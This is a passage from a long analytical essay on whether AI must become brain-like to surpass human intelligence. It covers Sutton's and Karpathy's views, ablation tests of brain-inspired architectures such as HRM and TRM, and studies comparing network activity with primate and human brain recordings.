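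Sutton and Javed doubt that simulations can close this gap, because the real world contains friction, worn motors and other people. An interviewer pointed out that newer self-driving companies train largely in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it differed from the road. Javed would rather have the agent build and correct its own simulator, which would save a great deal of labour. But if engineers can correct a simulator well enough to produce a safe driver, learning as an animal does is not necessary.

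Sutton also argues that animals never learn movement from examples of the right answer. A child hears the word "Paris", but nobody can tell the child which muscles to move to say it. Javed adds that one person's muscle movements would make the wrong sound in another person's mouth. This is true of animals, but robots can learn movement from examples because they can have identical bodies. An operator can steer one robot through a task, record every motor command and use the recording to train a thousand others.

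How much physical skill matters depends on what counts as surpassing people. The usual definition covers cognitive performance, so a machine could meet it without being able to fold a shirt. To outdo a surgeon or an experimental chemist, it would still need some way to act in the world, though it might do so by directing people.

### Squirrels and ghosts

Sutton and Karpathy disagree about whether animals are the right model for AI. Sutton told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and called language a small veneer on top. Squirrels learn about their world without going to school, whereas LLMs imitate what people say and, in Sutton's view, have no goal in the world and no way to find out whether they said the right thing.

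Sutton wants agents to learn from the consequences of their own actions. The method he helped invent for this, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate V of how well things will turn out from each situation s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation, r is any reward received on the way and α is a small step size. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, then captures a piece and raises the estimate to 0.70. No reward has arrived yet, so with α = 0.1 the estimate for the earlier position rises by 0.02, to 0.52. The improvement also reinforces the capture, long before the game ends. Similarly, someone with a ten-year plan for a company can learn from a good first month. Some dopamine neurons seem to signal a similar error, so animals and machines may share this algorithm.

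Sutton can defend both the bitter lesson and animal-like learning because the two are compatible. The bitter lesson is a warning against building human knowledge into AI. Learning from experience builds in very little, and it can use as much computation as engineers can supply. LLMs also make good use of computation, but much of what they learn comes from human writing, which is limited. Sutton therefore expects agents that learn from experience to overtake them, just as AlphaZero overtook programs that learned from human games. He borrows a general way of learning from animals, but not their instincts or the wiring of their brains. He told Sequoia Capital that animals are a source of inspiration but not a constraint.

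Karpathy thinks animals are the wrong model for AI because engineers aren't repeating evolution. He told Patel that engineers are building "ghosts or spirits", digital entities formed by imitating what people have put on the internet. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) suggests that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds. He would still like to make ghosts somewhat more like animals over time.

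The history of AI gives each of them some support. AlphaZero's success favours Sutton, though Go suited his approach unusually well, since a program can easily play millions of games and the rules always determine who won. Karpathy once worked on a project at OpenAI to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because an agent pressing keys at random almost never earned a reward. Agents can now do such work because they start from an LLM. For most work, starting from human knowledge looks better for now, though Sutton may be right that it will eventually limit machines.

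OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, which undercuts an argument Sutton made a month later. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his view that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. The theorems of 2026 don't answer his better point, that mathematics supplies its own rules, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions will do.

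By 2026, the disagreement had narrowed. Sutton granted that LLMs were a breakthrough and estimated that using language skilfully makes up perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that the big disagreement was about whether to let models learn afterwards. Karpathy had also listed the lack of continual learning among the main problems with AI agents.

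Of these gaps, learning without forgetting and learning from scarce data are the most likely to stop a machine from surpassing people, if any could. A model won't learn a skill from more electricity and more text if nobody has written that skill down and the model can practise it only on the job. But a machine could acquire such a skill by any method that lets it learn without forgetting, and Sutton's own proposed remedy is an improved version of backpropagation.

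## Do brain-inspired designs win in controlled tests?

Even if AI doesn't have to copy the brain, copying it might be the easiest way to improve AI. Engineers have built many brain-inspired designs, AI systems with a feature deliberately copied from how nervous systems are structured, grow or learn. Some have beaten much larger conventional models. But they usually differ from those models in several ways, so a win doesn't show that the biological feature was responsible.

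### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares two systems that differ only in the biological feature. They should have the same number of parameters, learn from the same data and use the same amount of computation. Equal parameters don't guarantee equal computation, because a network can apply the same weights repeatedly, and applying them 16 times takes 16 times as much arithmetic as applying them once. Both systems also need the same amount of tuning, since a design that its inventors have adjusted for months will often beat one they set up in an afternoon.

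The most useful evidence comes from ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. If engineers replace a module based on the hippocampus with an ordinary one of the same size and the scores stay the same, the resemblance wasn't helping.

Small differences in score may also be due to chance. A system that solves 44% of 400 puzzles would typically score two or three percentage points higher or lower on another 400 of the same difficulty.

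### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has had unusually thorough testing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, started from the observation that higher areas of the brain's cortex work on longer timescales than lower ones, with signals passing back and forth between them. They built a network from two modules, each a small transformer, which works on a puzzle as follows:

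1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
2. The slow module updates once, using the fast module's result.
3. Steps 1 and 2 happen again, and the model produces an answer.
4. The model starts another round from the state it has reached, for up to 16 rounds.

The slow module is supposed to plan while the fast one works out the details. Each round has six module updates, and each module has four layers, so 16 rounds amount to 384 layers of processing, compared with eight if each layer were used only once.

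Wang and colleagues also wanted HRM to learn in a more brain-like way. Ordinary training for a network with loops sends the error back through every earlier step, which requires a complete record of those steps, and brains probably don't keep one. HRM instead sends the error back only through the last update of each module.

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM, which has 27 million parameters, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule, such as "extend every line to the edge", from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5%.

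ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested which parts of HRM mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on 100 hidden tasks and gives the original claim as 41%. The lower score is still impressive for such a small model, although HRM scored only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

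The repeated rounds made much more difference. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with 16 rounds but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

ARC Prize also found that HRM doesn't receive a puzzle's examples when it answers. Its input is the new grid and an identification number, which it learned during training to match with the puzzle's rule. It therefore can't attempt a new puzzle without more training, whereas a person can look at the examples.

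Improving an answer in rounds is an old method in mathematics, though the rounds could also be called a biological feature because Wang and colleagues cite the brain's feedback connections as a reason for them. For example, one can find the square root of 10 by guessing 3, then averaging 3 with 10/3 to get 3.167. Averaging 3.167 with 10/3.167 gives 3.162, which is correct to three decimal places. Engineers had also built transformers with loops years before HRM.

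A later experiment supports the view that looping matters more than hierarchy. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with other networks of about the same size on very hard sudoku puzzles. A plain transformer that made a single pass solved less than 1% of them. A transformer that ran in a loop, without separate fast and slow modules, solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM, while using only eight layers per round compared with HRM's 24. That score came from the best of several saved versions, and a version saved two training passes later solved only 25.4%, so it is safer to call the looped transformer and HRM about equal.

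Rodrigues and Kang also interfered with each module to see what it was doing. In sudoku, the slow module held the developing solution, but in mazes the fast module held most of the unfinished path, so the division between planner and worker did not apply to both tasks. Another analysis, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), found that HRM tends to settle on the first stable state it reaches, even if it is a wrong answer.

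### Removing the biology

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) removed HRM's biological rationale and second network. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network for both jobs. With 7 million parameters, it scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%.

TRM still keeps two separate states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau describes them as the current answer and the working notes, much like the inked digits and pencil marks of someone solving a sudoku. Storing everything in one state cut TRM's accuracy on hard sudokus from 87.4% to 71.9%, and splitting the notes into several states cut it to 77.6%. So HRM's two states were a good idea, but for a reason that has little to do with fast and slow brain areas.

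The biggest gain came from dropping HRM's brain-like learning shortcut. TRM solved 56.5% of the sudokus with the shortcut and 87.4% when the error went back through a whole cycle of updates. Using two networks instead of one lowered the score less, to 82.4%.

Others have improved these models with ideas from mathematics and engineering. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, used the theory of differential equations to make the loop settle reliably, and reached 93.7% on the same kind of sudoku with 5 million parameters. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, replaced TRM's transformer layers with a mixture of attention and Mamba-2, another standard component. The score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 43.9% to 45.9%, but the sudoku score fell from 72.2% to 66.5%. If Mamba-2 had come from neuroscience,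 readers might have mistaken the ARC-AGI-1 gain alone for evidence that biology helps.

### The same design at a billion parameters

HRM did better in a larger test. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter version on language and compared it with transformers that used about the same training computation. They also tested two changes unrelated to the brain. One was to train the model to predict only the answers, not the questions. The other was to let each word in a question draw on the words after it as well as those before it. The scores below are for the MMLU exam questions.

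| Training method | Transformer | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction of all the text | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Predicting answers only | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Answers only, with questions read in both directions | 53.2% | 60.7% |

HRM beat the transformer under all three training methods. The two changes to the training method improved the transformer's score by 12.6 points, and switching to HRM added another 7.6. A transformer with three billion parameters, trained with about the same computation, scored 56.7%, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage.

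Again, much of the advantage probably comes from looping. On DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, HRM scored 82.2%, a looped design without HRM's two modules scored 79.9%, and the one-billion-parameter transformer scored 75.3%. But the hierarchy of two modules may contribute something at this scale. TRM, which had beaten HRM on puzzles, became unstable at a billion parameters and scored 67.6% on school mathematics problems, compared with HRM's 84.5%. TRM had to use fewer loops to fit the same amount of computation, which may explain the result.

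This is good evidence that a brain-inspired design can be useful. Independent tests would be stronger evidence, because the company that invented HRM ran these ones and developed a special technique to keep its own model stable. The comparisons also lack a version with two separate modules running at the same speed, which would show whether the difference in speed matters. The company says HRM-Text used 100 to 900 times fewer training tokens than well-known models with similar scores. That comparison isn't controlled, since those models learned largely from raw text, and the table shows how much a plain transformer gains from learning only to answer questions.

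### A language model made of neurons

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model designed as a network of neurons that affect one another through local connections. Only about 5% of the neurons are active at a time. While the model reads, some connections follow Hebb's rule. If one neuron outputs 0.5 and another then outputs 0.8, the connection between them grows by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. These changing connections serve as the model's working memory.

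The Dragon Hatchling paper compares a version of the model adapted for graphics processors with transformers in the style of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Across sizes from 10 million to a billion parameters, Dragon Hatchling performed about as well as the transformers when trained on the same data. In a translation test based on debates in the European Parliament, a version with extra controls on the flow of information matched the transformer at every size.

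Matching GPT-2 is a respectable result, but the two models didn't use equal computation. Dragon Hatchling uses the same weights in every layer, so a ten-layer version applies each weight about ten times per token, while an ordinary transformer applies most of its weights once. Skipping inactive neurons could save some of that computation, though the simple version doesn't do so. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and developers have improved transformers considerably since then.

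Dragon Hatchling also resembles a transformer more than its description suggests. Kosowski and colleagues show that its Hebbian memory is mathematically a simplified form of attention. The same procedure can therefore be written to look like a brain or like a transformer, which makes it harder to say which of the two designs is the biological one when assessing the necessity claim.

In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) adapted the design for puzzles and called it "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". Unlike HRM, BDH-CQ works out the rule from the examples it is given, without changing its weights. With 150 million parameters, it solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for $0.0007 each. A small OpenAI model that scored 34.2% cost about 11 times as much after a price cut, though this compares BDH-CQ's hardware cost with the price OpenAI charges customers.

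BDH-CQ's weaknesses are clear in simpler tasks. After examples with up to four bars, it sorted five bars by height almost perfectly, but it sorted eight correctly in only one of 24 attempts. The company keeps the exact update rules secret, so nobody outside it can remove the brain-inspired parts and measure the effect.

### A fly larva's wiring

Engineers can also copy an actual brain instead of borrowing a principle. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a network from the connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of a fruit-fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They fixed the strength of each of these connections and trained only the links that carried images in and answers out.

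The network identified 98% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test, and 58% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. A network with a fixed random middle layer and the same number of trainable weights scored 97% and 52%. Both networks are weak by modern standards, since ordinary image networks, with all their layers trained, score well over 90% on CIFAR-10.

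Yu and colleagues did not compare the connectome with randomly rewired copies. A rewired copy would keep the number of neurons and connections, and ideally each neuron's number of connections, but change which neurons are connected. Without that control, the six-point advantage might come from having few connections, or from signals circulating for several steps, rather than from the wiring pattern that evolved.

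Two of their other results suggest that the exact wiring isn't very important. They enlarged the network up to five times by adding neurons with random connections that followed the connectome's broad statistics, and accuracy kept rising. They also fed the images in through different groups of sensory neurons. With little training data, 26 neurons connected with breathing did better than 29 connected with sight. If the network's success came from wiring that evolved for vision, the sight neurons should have done better. However, the larva was only six hours old, so its visual circuits may have been immature.

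In the same study's test on chess puzzles, a version with about two million parameters beat a transformer of equal size. When the researchers let it search six moves ahead, it reached 91.7% and beat a larger transformer that had no such search. A trained network also processed each position before passing it to the fly's connections. A more informative test would keep the trained network and the search but replace the fly's wiring.

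### Spikes, cortical columns and living neurons

Most artificial neurons output a number at every step. In a spiking network, each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and sends a pulse only when its total crosses a threshold. A silent neuron needs little energy on suitable hardware, so the main attraction of spiking networks is energy efficiency.

The largest spiking models don't provide a clean comparison. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described SpikingBrain, a pair of language models with 7 and 76 billion parameters. They started with the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer, modified the design, and continued training on about 150 billion more tokens. The result shows that a model can remain capable after conversion to a more brain-like form, but not that a spiking network could have learned those abilities as well from scratch.

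Smaller studies allow finer control. In *Dual-axis attribution of zebrafish tectal microcircuits for energy-efficient and robust neuro-computing*, Li, Zhang and Zhou (2026) built a spiking network from the connections between 52 cell types in a zebrafish's visual system, then removed groups of these cell types one at a time. One group seemed to save energy and another to keep the network stable. Modules based on these groups then helped an ordinary image network cope with less computation and with noisy pictures. Li and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the design is better in general.

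Numenta, a company founded by Jeff Hawkins, took a different idea from the cortex. Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory holds that each of the cortex's many small columns learns models of whole objects, and that the columns vote on what they are sensing. A system called Monty applies this theory by moving simulated sensors over objects. In tests published in 2025, it learned to recognise 77 household objects from little experience and could add new ones without forgetting the old, which makes it promising for continual learning. But Monty was designed to recognise rigid objects by moving over their surfaces, so the tests are little evidence of how well it would handle language or mathematics.

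The most literal brain-inspired design uses living neurons. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip could control the paddle in a simple version of the video game Pong. Cultures that received feedback about the ball improved, while control cultures without feedback did not. In a later comparison, the neurons improved more than standard reinforcement learning programs given the same small number of rallies. However, such programs can play millions of rallies, and a few lines of code that move the paddle towards the ball would beat both the neurons and the learning programs. The experiments are evidence that living neurons learn quickly from little experience, but not yet that they can do difficult tasks.

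### From small tests to the largest models

Small experiments can show that a biological feature isn't needed for a particular result, as TRM did for HRM's puzzle scores. They are less reliable for predicting how a design will perform at a larger scale. HRM-Text's comparisons used about 10²¹ arithmetic operations per model, while Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 38,000 times as many, to train the largest Llama 3.1. If a design had a 20% advantage that halved with every tenfold increase in computation, less than 1% would remain at Llama's scale.

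The advantage could also grow. TRM's trouble at a billion parameters shows that the ranking of two designs can reverse, and in 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google found that which of several architectures performed best depended on model size. Testing each design at many sizes and comparing the trends is therefore more informative than a win at one size. Kosowski and colleagues did this for Dragon Hatchling, but their largest models were still small by current standards.

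In *A Miniature Brain Transformer*, Jeong (2026) added modules based on the thalamus, amygdala, prefrontal cortex and cerebellum to a small network, and tested seven variants on recalling pairs of symbols and adding one to a digit. The ablation is systematic, and its clearest finding is that two memory banks took on different jobs only after the prefrontal module was added. The results don't show whether a large language model would benefit from such a module.

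Supporters of brain-inspired designs can object that the contest is unfair. As Seol noted, transformers suit today's chips, and Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware. Thousands of engineers have also spent years finding good settings for transformers. The objection is valid for spiking networks, since a graphics processor gains little from silent neurons unless somebody writes special software to skip them.

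The objection is weaker for the best-tested designs. HRM's modules are transformers and run well on ordinary chips, and in the ARC Prize experiment the plain transformer was the one that had no tuning. Researchers can also partly correct for hardware by counting arithmetic operations instead of time or money. But a good design may never be tested at full scale if it needs a chip that nobody makes.

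Leading AI companies have the money for such tests and strong reasons to run them, since a design that halved the cost of training would save them billions of dollars. But they would probably keep a successful design secret, so the fact that none of them is known to use a brain-inspired design is only weak evidence against such designs.

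## Do networks become more like brains as they become more capable?

Training could have made the leading AI models brain-like even if nobody designed them to be, much as evolution gave octopuses and people similar eyes. If a machine can surpass people only by using algorithms like the brain's, networks should become more brain-like as they become more capable. Researchers can test this prediction by comparing activity inside networks with brain recordings from monkeys and people.

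### How researchers measure the likeness

Brain alignment is how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same input. For vision, a typical test goes like this:

1. Show the same pictures to an animal and to a network. Record how strongly each of the animal's neurons responds to each picture, and do the same for the artificial neurons in one layer of the network.
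2. Using 90% of the pictures, fit a formula that predicts each real neuron's response from a weighted sum of the artificial neurons' outputs.
3. Use the formula to predict the responses to the other 10%, and calculate how closely the predictions correlate with the real responses.
4. Divide the result by the best score that the noise in the recordings allows.

Suppose the best formula for one real neuron adds three times the output of artificial neuron A to the output of artificial neuron B. If a new picture gives A an output of 2 and B an output of 1, the formula predicts a response of 7. If the predictions rise and fall with the real responses across all the new pictures, the score is close to 1.

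A high score doesn't show that the network and the brain use the same algorithm. Both might work out that a picture contains a dog, but through different steps. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine networks with different designs and found that all of them predicted human brain activity well after training and fitting.

In a more extreme example, *Monkey See, Model Knew* compared several kinds of network with the visual areas of four people and six macaques who looked at 1,000 captioned photographs. Language models, which had learned only from text, predicted activity in both species' visual areas. Macaques can't read captions and the language models couldn't see the photographs, so the two are very unlikely to have used the same procedure, but both had information about what the photographs showed.

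Similarity scores can also give too much weight to simple features. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that networks may represent simple features more strongly than complicated ones, even when both matter equally to what the network does. A network and a brain could then score as similar mainly because both respond to the same simple features.

### More accurate vision, less like a monkey's

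The early results fit the necessity claim. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes how Daniel Yamins and colleagues found in 2013 that networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex do. This late stage of the primate visual system is important for recognising objects. A network trained only to classify pictures even predicted these neurons' responses better than one trained directly to predict them. For several years, more accurate networks also had higher brain alignment.

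That trend has since reversed. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark, alignment with IT rose with accuracy on the ImageNet photographs until networks reached about 70%. The best networks at that point explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and networks with higher accuracy had lower alignment. Linsley and colleagues found the same pattern in separate recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes. Of the hundreds of networks they tested, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the monkeys' neural responses only as well as MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019.

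The networks also based their decisions on different evidence from people. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture they thought important for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. One moderately accurate network captured about half of the variation in people's marks, but agreement fell steeply among more accurate networks, which relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. A network that identifies a fish partly from a photographer's watermark is using a different procedure from a person, even if both get the answer right. These comparisons are more direct evidence of that difference than a low alignment score.

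Some networks may score higher on ImageNet by exploiting watermarks rather than by getting better at seeing, but Linsley and colleagues found similar reversals when they measured accuracy on harder versions of the test. They also found that the divergence is avoidable, because alignment with IT improved when they trained networks to rely on the parts of pictures that people had marked. So a network can become more like a primate's visual system, but recent increases in accuracy haven't had that effect by themselves.

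### Six hundred networks under controlled conditions

Public networks differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what changes their alignment. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the size and the number of training pictures. They compared the networks with recordings from four areas of the primate visual system. They also measured behavioural alignment, which is how closely a network's pattern of confusions between objects matches that of primates. Two formulas summarise the results:

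Neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55/C^0.16

Behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4/C^0.06

Here C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations, and 1 is a perfect score. Increasing the computation from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations raises predicted neural alignment from 0.39 to 0.44 and behavioural alignment from 0.30 to 0.47. If the formulas still hold at 10²² operations, another hundredfold increase would add only 0.02 to neural alignment but 0.13 to behavioural alignment. Under its formula, neural alignment can never exceed 0.48.

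Convolutional networks had fairly high neural alignment even before training, as one might expect from a design inspired by research on the visual system, but the other designs reached similar levels when they had enough pictures to learn from. Alignment also levelled off in networks trained without labels.

Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline, perhaps because the most accurate public networks were trained on far more pictures. Neither result shows networks becoming steadily more like brains as they become more capable. The gap between the two formulas also suggests that a network can come to make the same mistakes as a primate without its internal activity becoming much more like a primate's, which matters for the necessity claim.

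A brain's response to a picture includes a lot that has nothing to do with recognising the object, so a network might recognise objects in the same way as a brain without reproducing that part of the response. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei tried to exclude that part from the comparison. For two categories, such as cars and boats, they used a monkey's neural responses to place each picture on a line from most car-like to most boat-like. They did the same for each network and checked whether the same pictures fell near the middle, where the decision is hard.

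The positions correlated at 0.57 between two monkeys, but at only 0.29 on average between the monkeys and 43 networks. More accurate networks matched the monkeys less closely, with a correlation of −0.70. Two monkeys are a small sample, but the networks matched one another about as well as the monkeys did. The networks seem to have learned similar ways of sorting pictures that differ from the monkeys' way.

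### Can a brain predict a network?

The usual test measures only how well a network's activity predicts a brain's. Suppose a network has 1,000 artificial neurons and 200 of them carry everything that a monkey's neurons respond to. The formula that makes the predictions can ignore the other 800, so the network could get a perfect score even if most of its activity had no counterpart in the monkey. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) recommends predicting in both directions, as researchers would if they were comparing two animals. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a network's activity should differ from a brain's no more than one individual's brain activity differs from another's.

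In March 2026, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar published a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that tested how well activity in artificial networks predicts activity in the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and the reverse. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, and another 300 that showed the objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. Their abstract, *Reverse Predictivity*, reports that networks which explained about 50% of the variation in macaque IT often contained artificial neurons that IT activity could not predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions, so the imbalance is unlikely to come from the method alone.

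The unmatched artificial neurons might be part of a strategy that brains don't use, or they may contribute very little. An earlier report, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), found that the artificial neurons that brain activity predicted best were also better at predicting which objects people and macaques could tell apart. This connects the matched neurons with primate-like behaviour, but it doesn't show what the unmatched ones contribute to the network's accuracy. Switching off the unmatched neurons could help to settle this. If the network became much worse at recognising objects, its ability would depend on something that the recorded brain activity lacks.

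### Language models level off early

Researchers usually compare language models with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue. Each block contains many neurons, so fMRI is much coarser than the recordings from monkeys. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used scans of nine people listening to stories from a radio programme. They gave the stories' transcripts to Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and used the models' activity to predict the scans.

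Earlier studies found that larger models predicted brain scans better, but Oota and colleagues found that the improvement largely stops at about 3 billion parameters. In the Qwen family, the 3-billion model scored 0.073 higher than the 1.5-billion model, but the 3-billion and 14-billion models did not differ.

The plateau in language, unlike the one in vision, is close to the top of the scale. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 0.92, where 1 is the estimated limit based on how well one person's scans predict another's. Larger models therefore had little room to improve, and they might resemble brains more closely in ways that fMRI can't detect, so this test can't show that language models stop becoming more brain-like at 3 billion parameters.

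A model's size can also distort the comparison. Larger models describe each word with a longer list of numbers, which can improve the formula's predictions even if the model is no more like a brain. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Schuler and colleagues, which reports that larger language models predict fMRI data less well once researchers control for the length of these lists.

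Brain alignment and linguistic skill can also change separately. Oota and colleagues compressed models by storing their weights less precisely or removing some of them. Compression often made the models worse at grammar and at following how sentences fit together, but usually had little effect on how well they predicted brain scans. Removing half of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's weights lowered its alignment only from 0.924 to 0.907. The 1-billion-parameter models, by contrast, kept much of their linguistic skill despite clearly lower alignment.

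### Making a language model less like a brain

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) provides evidence for the necessity claim through an experiment that deliberately reduced brain alignment in three small language models (BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama). Merlin and Toneva trained each model to keep predicting words in a text while removing whatever in its internal activity helped to predict the brain scans of people reading that text. Control models had the same training, but with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the words. Merlin and Toneva compared only pairs of models that predicted words about equally well but differed significantly in brain alignment.

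They then ran more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and reasoning, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. Overall, the models with reduced alignment did worse than the controls. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance with one set of scans and was inconsistent with the other, where the training had removed less of the alignment. Merlin and Toneva conclude that language models need brain alignment to stay competent at language.

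This result could come from losing information about language rather than from becoming less like a brain. Extra training alone can't be the reason, because the controls had it too. But the controls were trained with shuffled scans, which have nothing to do with the text, so their training would have removed little information about language. Real scans reflect the meanings of words and how they fit together, so a model that removes everything useful for predicting them also removes a lot of that information.

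The study's measure of competence makes this explanation more likely. A simple classifier was used to extract answers from each model's internal activity, where the training had removed information, rather than having the model answer questions itself. The models' ability to predict words, the task they were built for, stayed about the same. A better control would remove the same amount of information about the text without using brain scans to choose what to remove.

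Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the scans better. These models beat the controls in every comparison and the original models in most. Brain scans may therefore contain information that helps a small model learn language. The experiment doesn't show that a model has to get this information from a brain, or that a much larger model would gain anything from it.

### Do brains learn by backpropagation?

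A network could process information much as a brain does and still have learned to do so differently. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta by looking for traces of backpropagation in brain recordings (*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*). After activity has passed forward through a network's layers, backpropagation works back through them, calculating values called gradients. If the brain did something similar, gradients should predict brain activity, but later than the forward activity does and in reverse layer order.

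Raugel and colleagues used fMRI scans of eight people who each saw 10,000 natural scenes. To track the timing of brain activity, they used magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of four people looking at 22,500 pictures. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They focused on DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels, and repeated the main comparisons with other networks, for a total of eight.

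The forward activity matched the brain in roughly the expected order. Early layers best predicted the areas where visual processing begins and the first moments after a picture appeared, while deeper layers best predicted later areas and moments. Gradients also predicted brain activity, including some that the forward activity didn't explain, but not in the expected order. The match to brain activity peaked at the same time for gradients from every layer and for forward activity from the last layer. The areas where visual processing begins best matched gradients from deep layers instead of early ones. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks may represent similar things but probably learn them through fundamentally different mechanisms.

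The evidence is indirect, because neither fMRI nor MEG can detect learning at individual synapses. The gradients also came from the networks' own training goals. A brain that used backpropagation to reduce some other error would have different gradients, though it should still show a backward sequence.

An experiment from July 2026 found more similarity. MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* reports that Lynn Sörensen, James DiCarlo and Kar trained animals and a network with a brain-like design to identify the same objects. As the network improved, it reorganised itself in ways that closely paralleled changes in the animals' brains. This is compatible with Meta's result, because different learning rules can lead to similar changes.

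If Raugel and colleagues are right, brains don't use the learning rule behind almost all of AI's recent achievements. Someone who thinks AI must become like a natural mind to surpass human intelligence could still say that trained networks work like brains, but would have to give up the idea that a machine must learn as brains do.

### Are capable systems converging?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks become more alike as they improve, even if they have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances. They argued that it happens because the networks are all representing the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that they tested the hypothesis by measuring whether different models place the same items close together. For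 example, if an image model puts a photograph of a wolf near photographs of dogs and foxes, a language model should put the wolf's caption near the captions for the dogs and foxes.

*The Platonic Brain* (2026) points out that if the hypothesis also applies to brains, more capable networks should align more closely with them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends this claim to the human brain, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

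Some results support convergence with brains. *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which larger versions of DINOv3 developed more brain-like representations. The paper's own method compares the pattern of connections in a transformer's attention with networks in the resting human brain. Across 30 vision models, this likeness correlated weakly with ImageNet accuracy (0.266), and the correlation could easily be due to chance. With so few models, the study could also have missed a real but modest relationship.

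Part of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that making a network deeper or wider can systematically raise its similarity scores. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may be spurious, because larger networks offer more opportunities for chance correlations. Real convergence remains possible, but these criticisms make it risky to infer it from a rising score alone.

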